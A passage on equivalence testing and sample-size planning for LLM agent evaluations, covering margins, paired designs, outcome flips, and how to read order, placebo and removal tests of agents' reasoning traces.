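A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the two languages for four models. These differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

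Passing the test is meaningful because it is possible to fail. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one system matched GPT-5.2 within a margin of 5 points on 635 items, while another would have needed a margin of 12 points on the same items.

What a pass shows depends largely on the margin, which should be well below the effect of removing or replacing the thoughts. GPT-3.5-Turbo would narrowly pass with a margin of 10 points, but removing all its thoughts changed its score by only 6.7 points, so a pass at that margin wouldn't distinguish reordering the thoughts from deleting them. Opus lost 26.6 points with placebo thoughts, so showing that reordering lowered its score by less than 10 points would be informative.

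*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data support, as in the last column above, rather than choosing one. Readers have to decide whether that margin is small enough, but they can see how much the experiment has ruled out.

Equivalence takes a lot of data to establish. With independent sets of tasks, the number needed per condition is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ².

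The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error rate for each one-sided test. The 1.282 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of passing when there is no difference. The 20% chance of failing is split between the two tests, as in the formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. At 50% success, a 5-point margin requires 8.56 × 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,700 tasks per condition, and a 10-point margin requires about 430. If reordering has a small real effect, the test requires more tasks.

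Few published claims of equivalence are this explicit. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Official guidance covers more basic requirements. NIST's draft guide to testing language models and agents, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and making qualified claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agents from its own guide and refers evaluators to the NIST draft, among others.

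### Using the same tasks twice

Running both prompts on the same tasks considerably reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference. Some tasks are easy and others hard whatever the prompt, and a paired analysis removes this variation by looking only at tasks whose outcome changes. If *g* of *n* tasks go from failure to success and *l* go from success to failure, the success rate changes by (*g* − *l*)/*n*. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, checks whether *g* and *l* differ by more than chance would explain.

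Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired analysis typically needed less than half as many items as the other to detect a difference of the observed size.

For equivalence, the number of tasks becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / δ²,

where *d* is the share of tasks whose outcome changes. If 20% change, a 5-point margin takes about 690 tasks and a 10-point margin about 170. Singh's tables use 0.84 in place of 1.282, which would give 495 and 124. With those numbers, a test of two truly equivalent prompts would pass only about 60% of the time, because it has to pass on both sides.

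AlfWorld's usual test set has 134 tasks, which gives a margin of about 11 points under these assumptions. Running each prompt five times per task and averaging the results would reduce the margin to about 5 points if all the changes in outcome were run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that noise in the models' answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions, so repeated runs should often be worthwhile. Repeated runs can't show how the agent would do on other kinds of task.

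Pairing works only if the experimenter records which result belongs to which task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes of 5,000 problems in each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so its equivalence test had to use averages from three runs.

Tasks whose outcomes flip are worth reporting even when the average hardly changes. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

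Outcomes also flip between runs of an unedited prompt, so the rerun control is needed as the baseline. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of the same web agent can have nearly equal success rates and still disagree on many tasks. Suppose 20% of outcomes change between two runs of the ordinary prompt. If 21% change after reordering, the edit probably had very little effect, but if 35% change, reordering affected which tasks the agent completed, even if the overall success rate stayed the same.

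### Tasks that are too hard

Even a well-powered equivalence test can give a misleading result when the success rate is near zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed about 1% of 500 WebShop tasks with ordinary ReAct. An edit that eliminated every success would lower the score by one point, with a 90% interval extending to a loss of only 1.8 points, so it would pass a test with a 5-point margin.

The opposite problem arises when the success rate is near 100%, because a helpful edit can't raise it noticeably. A short pilot can prevent both problems. The most useful tasks are those the agent completes perhaps 40% to 80% of the time with its ordinary trace and clearly less often without it.

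### Reading the results together

The order, placebo and removal tests are more informative together. In the table below, "no" means that the edit passed the equivalence test and caused no more flips than a rerun. "Yes" means that success clearly rose or fell, or that the edit caused clearly more flips than a rerun. Any other result is unsettled, and the table doesn't cover it.

By that standard, none of the four agents in the ReAct study fits any row. The study gives twelve differences from ordinary ReAct, covering three edits for each of four models. Only two have 95% intervals that exclude zero: Opus did worse with placebo thoughts, and GPT-4-0613 did better with thoughts removed.

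| Order matters? | Placebo matters? | Removal matters? | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The agent probably doesn't use this trace, provided that the shuffle worked on the task where order has to matter. Redundancy and re-derivation are the main remaining doubts. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent uses the content but not the order, or recovers the order from other cues. |
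| No | No | Yes | Having a trace matters, but its content doesn't. Extra text, the format of the prompt or a limit on lines could be responsible. |
| No | Yes | No | The placebo text probably has an effect of its own. The agent can manage without the trace, but may still use it when it is there. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent probably uses both content and order, unless the reordered text disrupts it just by being odd. |
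| Yes | Yes | No | The agent reacts to the trace when it is there but can replace it when it is missing. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The result is ambiguous. The reordered text may be disruptive, or the placebo may prompt the agent to reason afresh. |
| Yes | No | No | The agent doesn't need the trace, but reordered text changes what it does, through either a misleading order or odd wording. |
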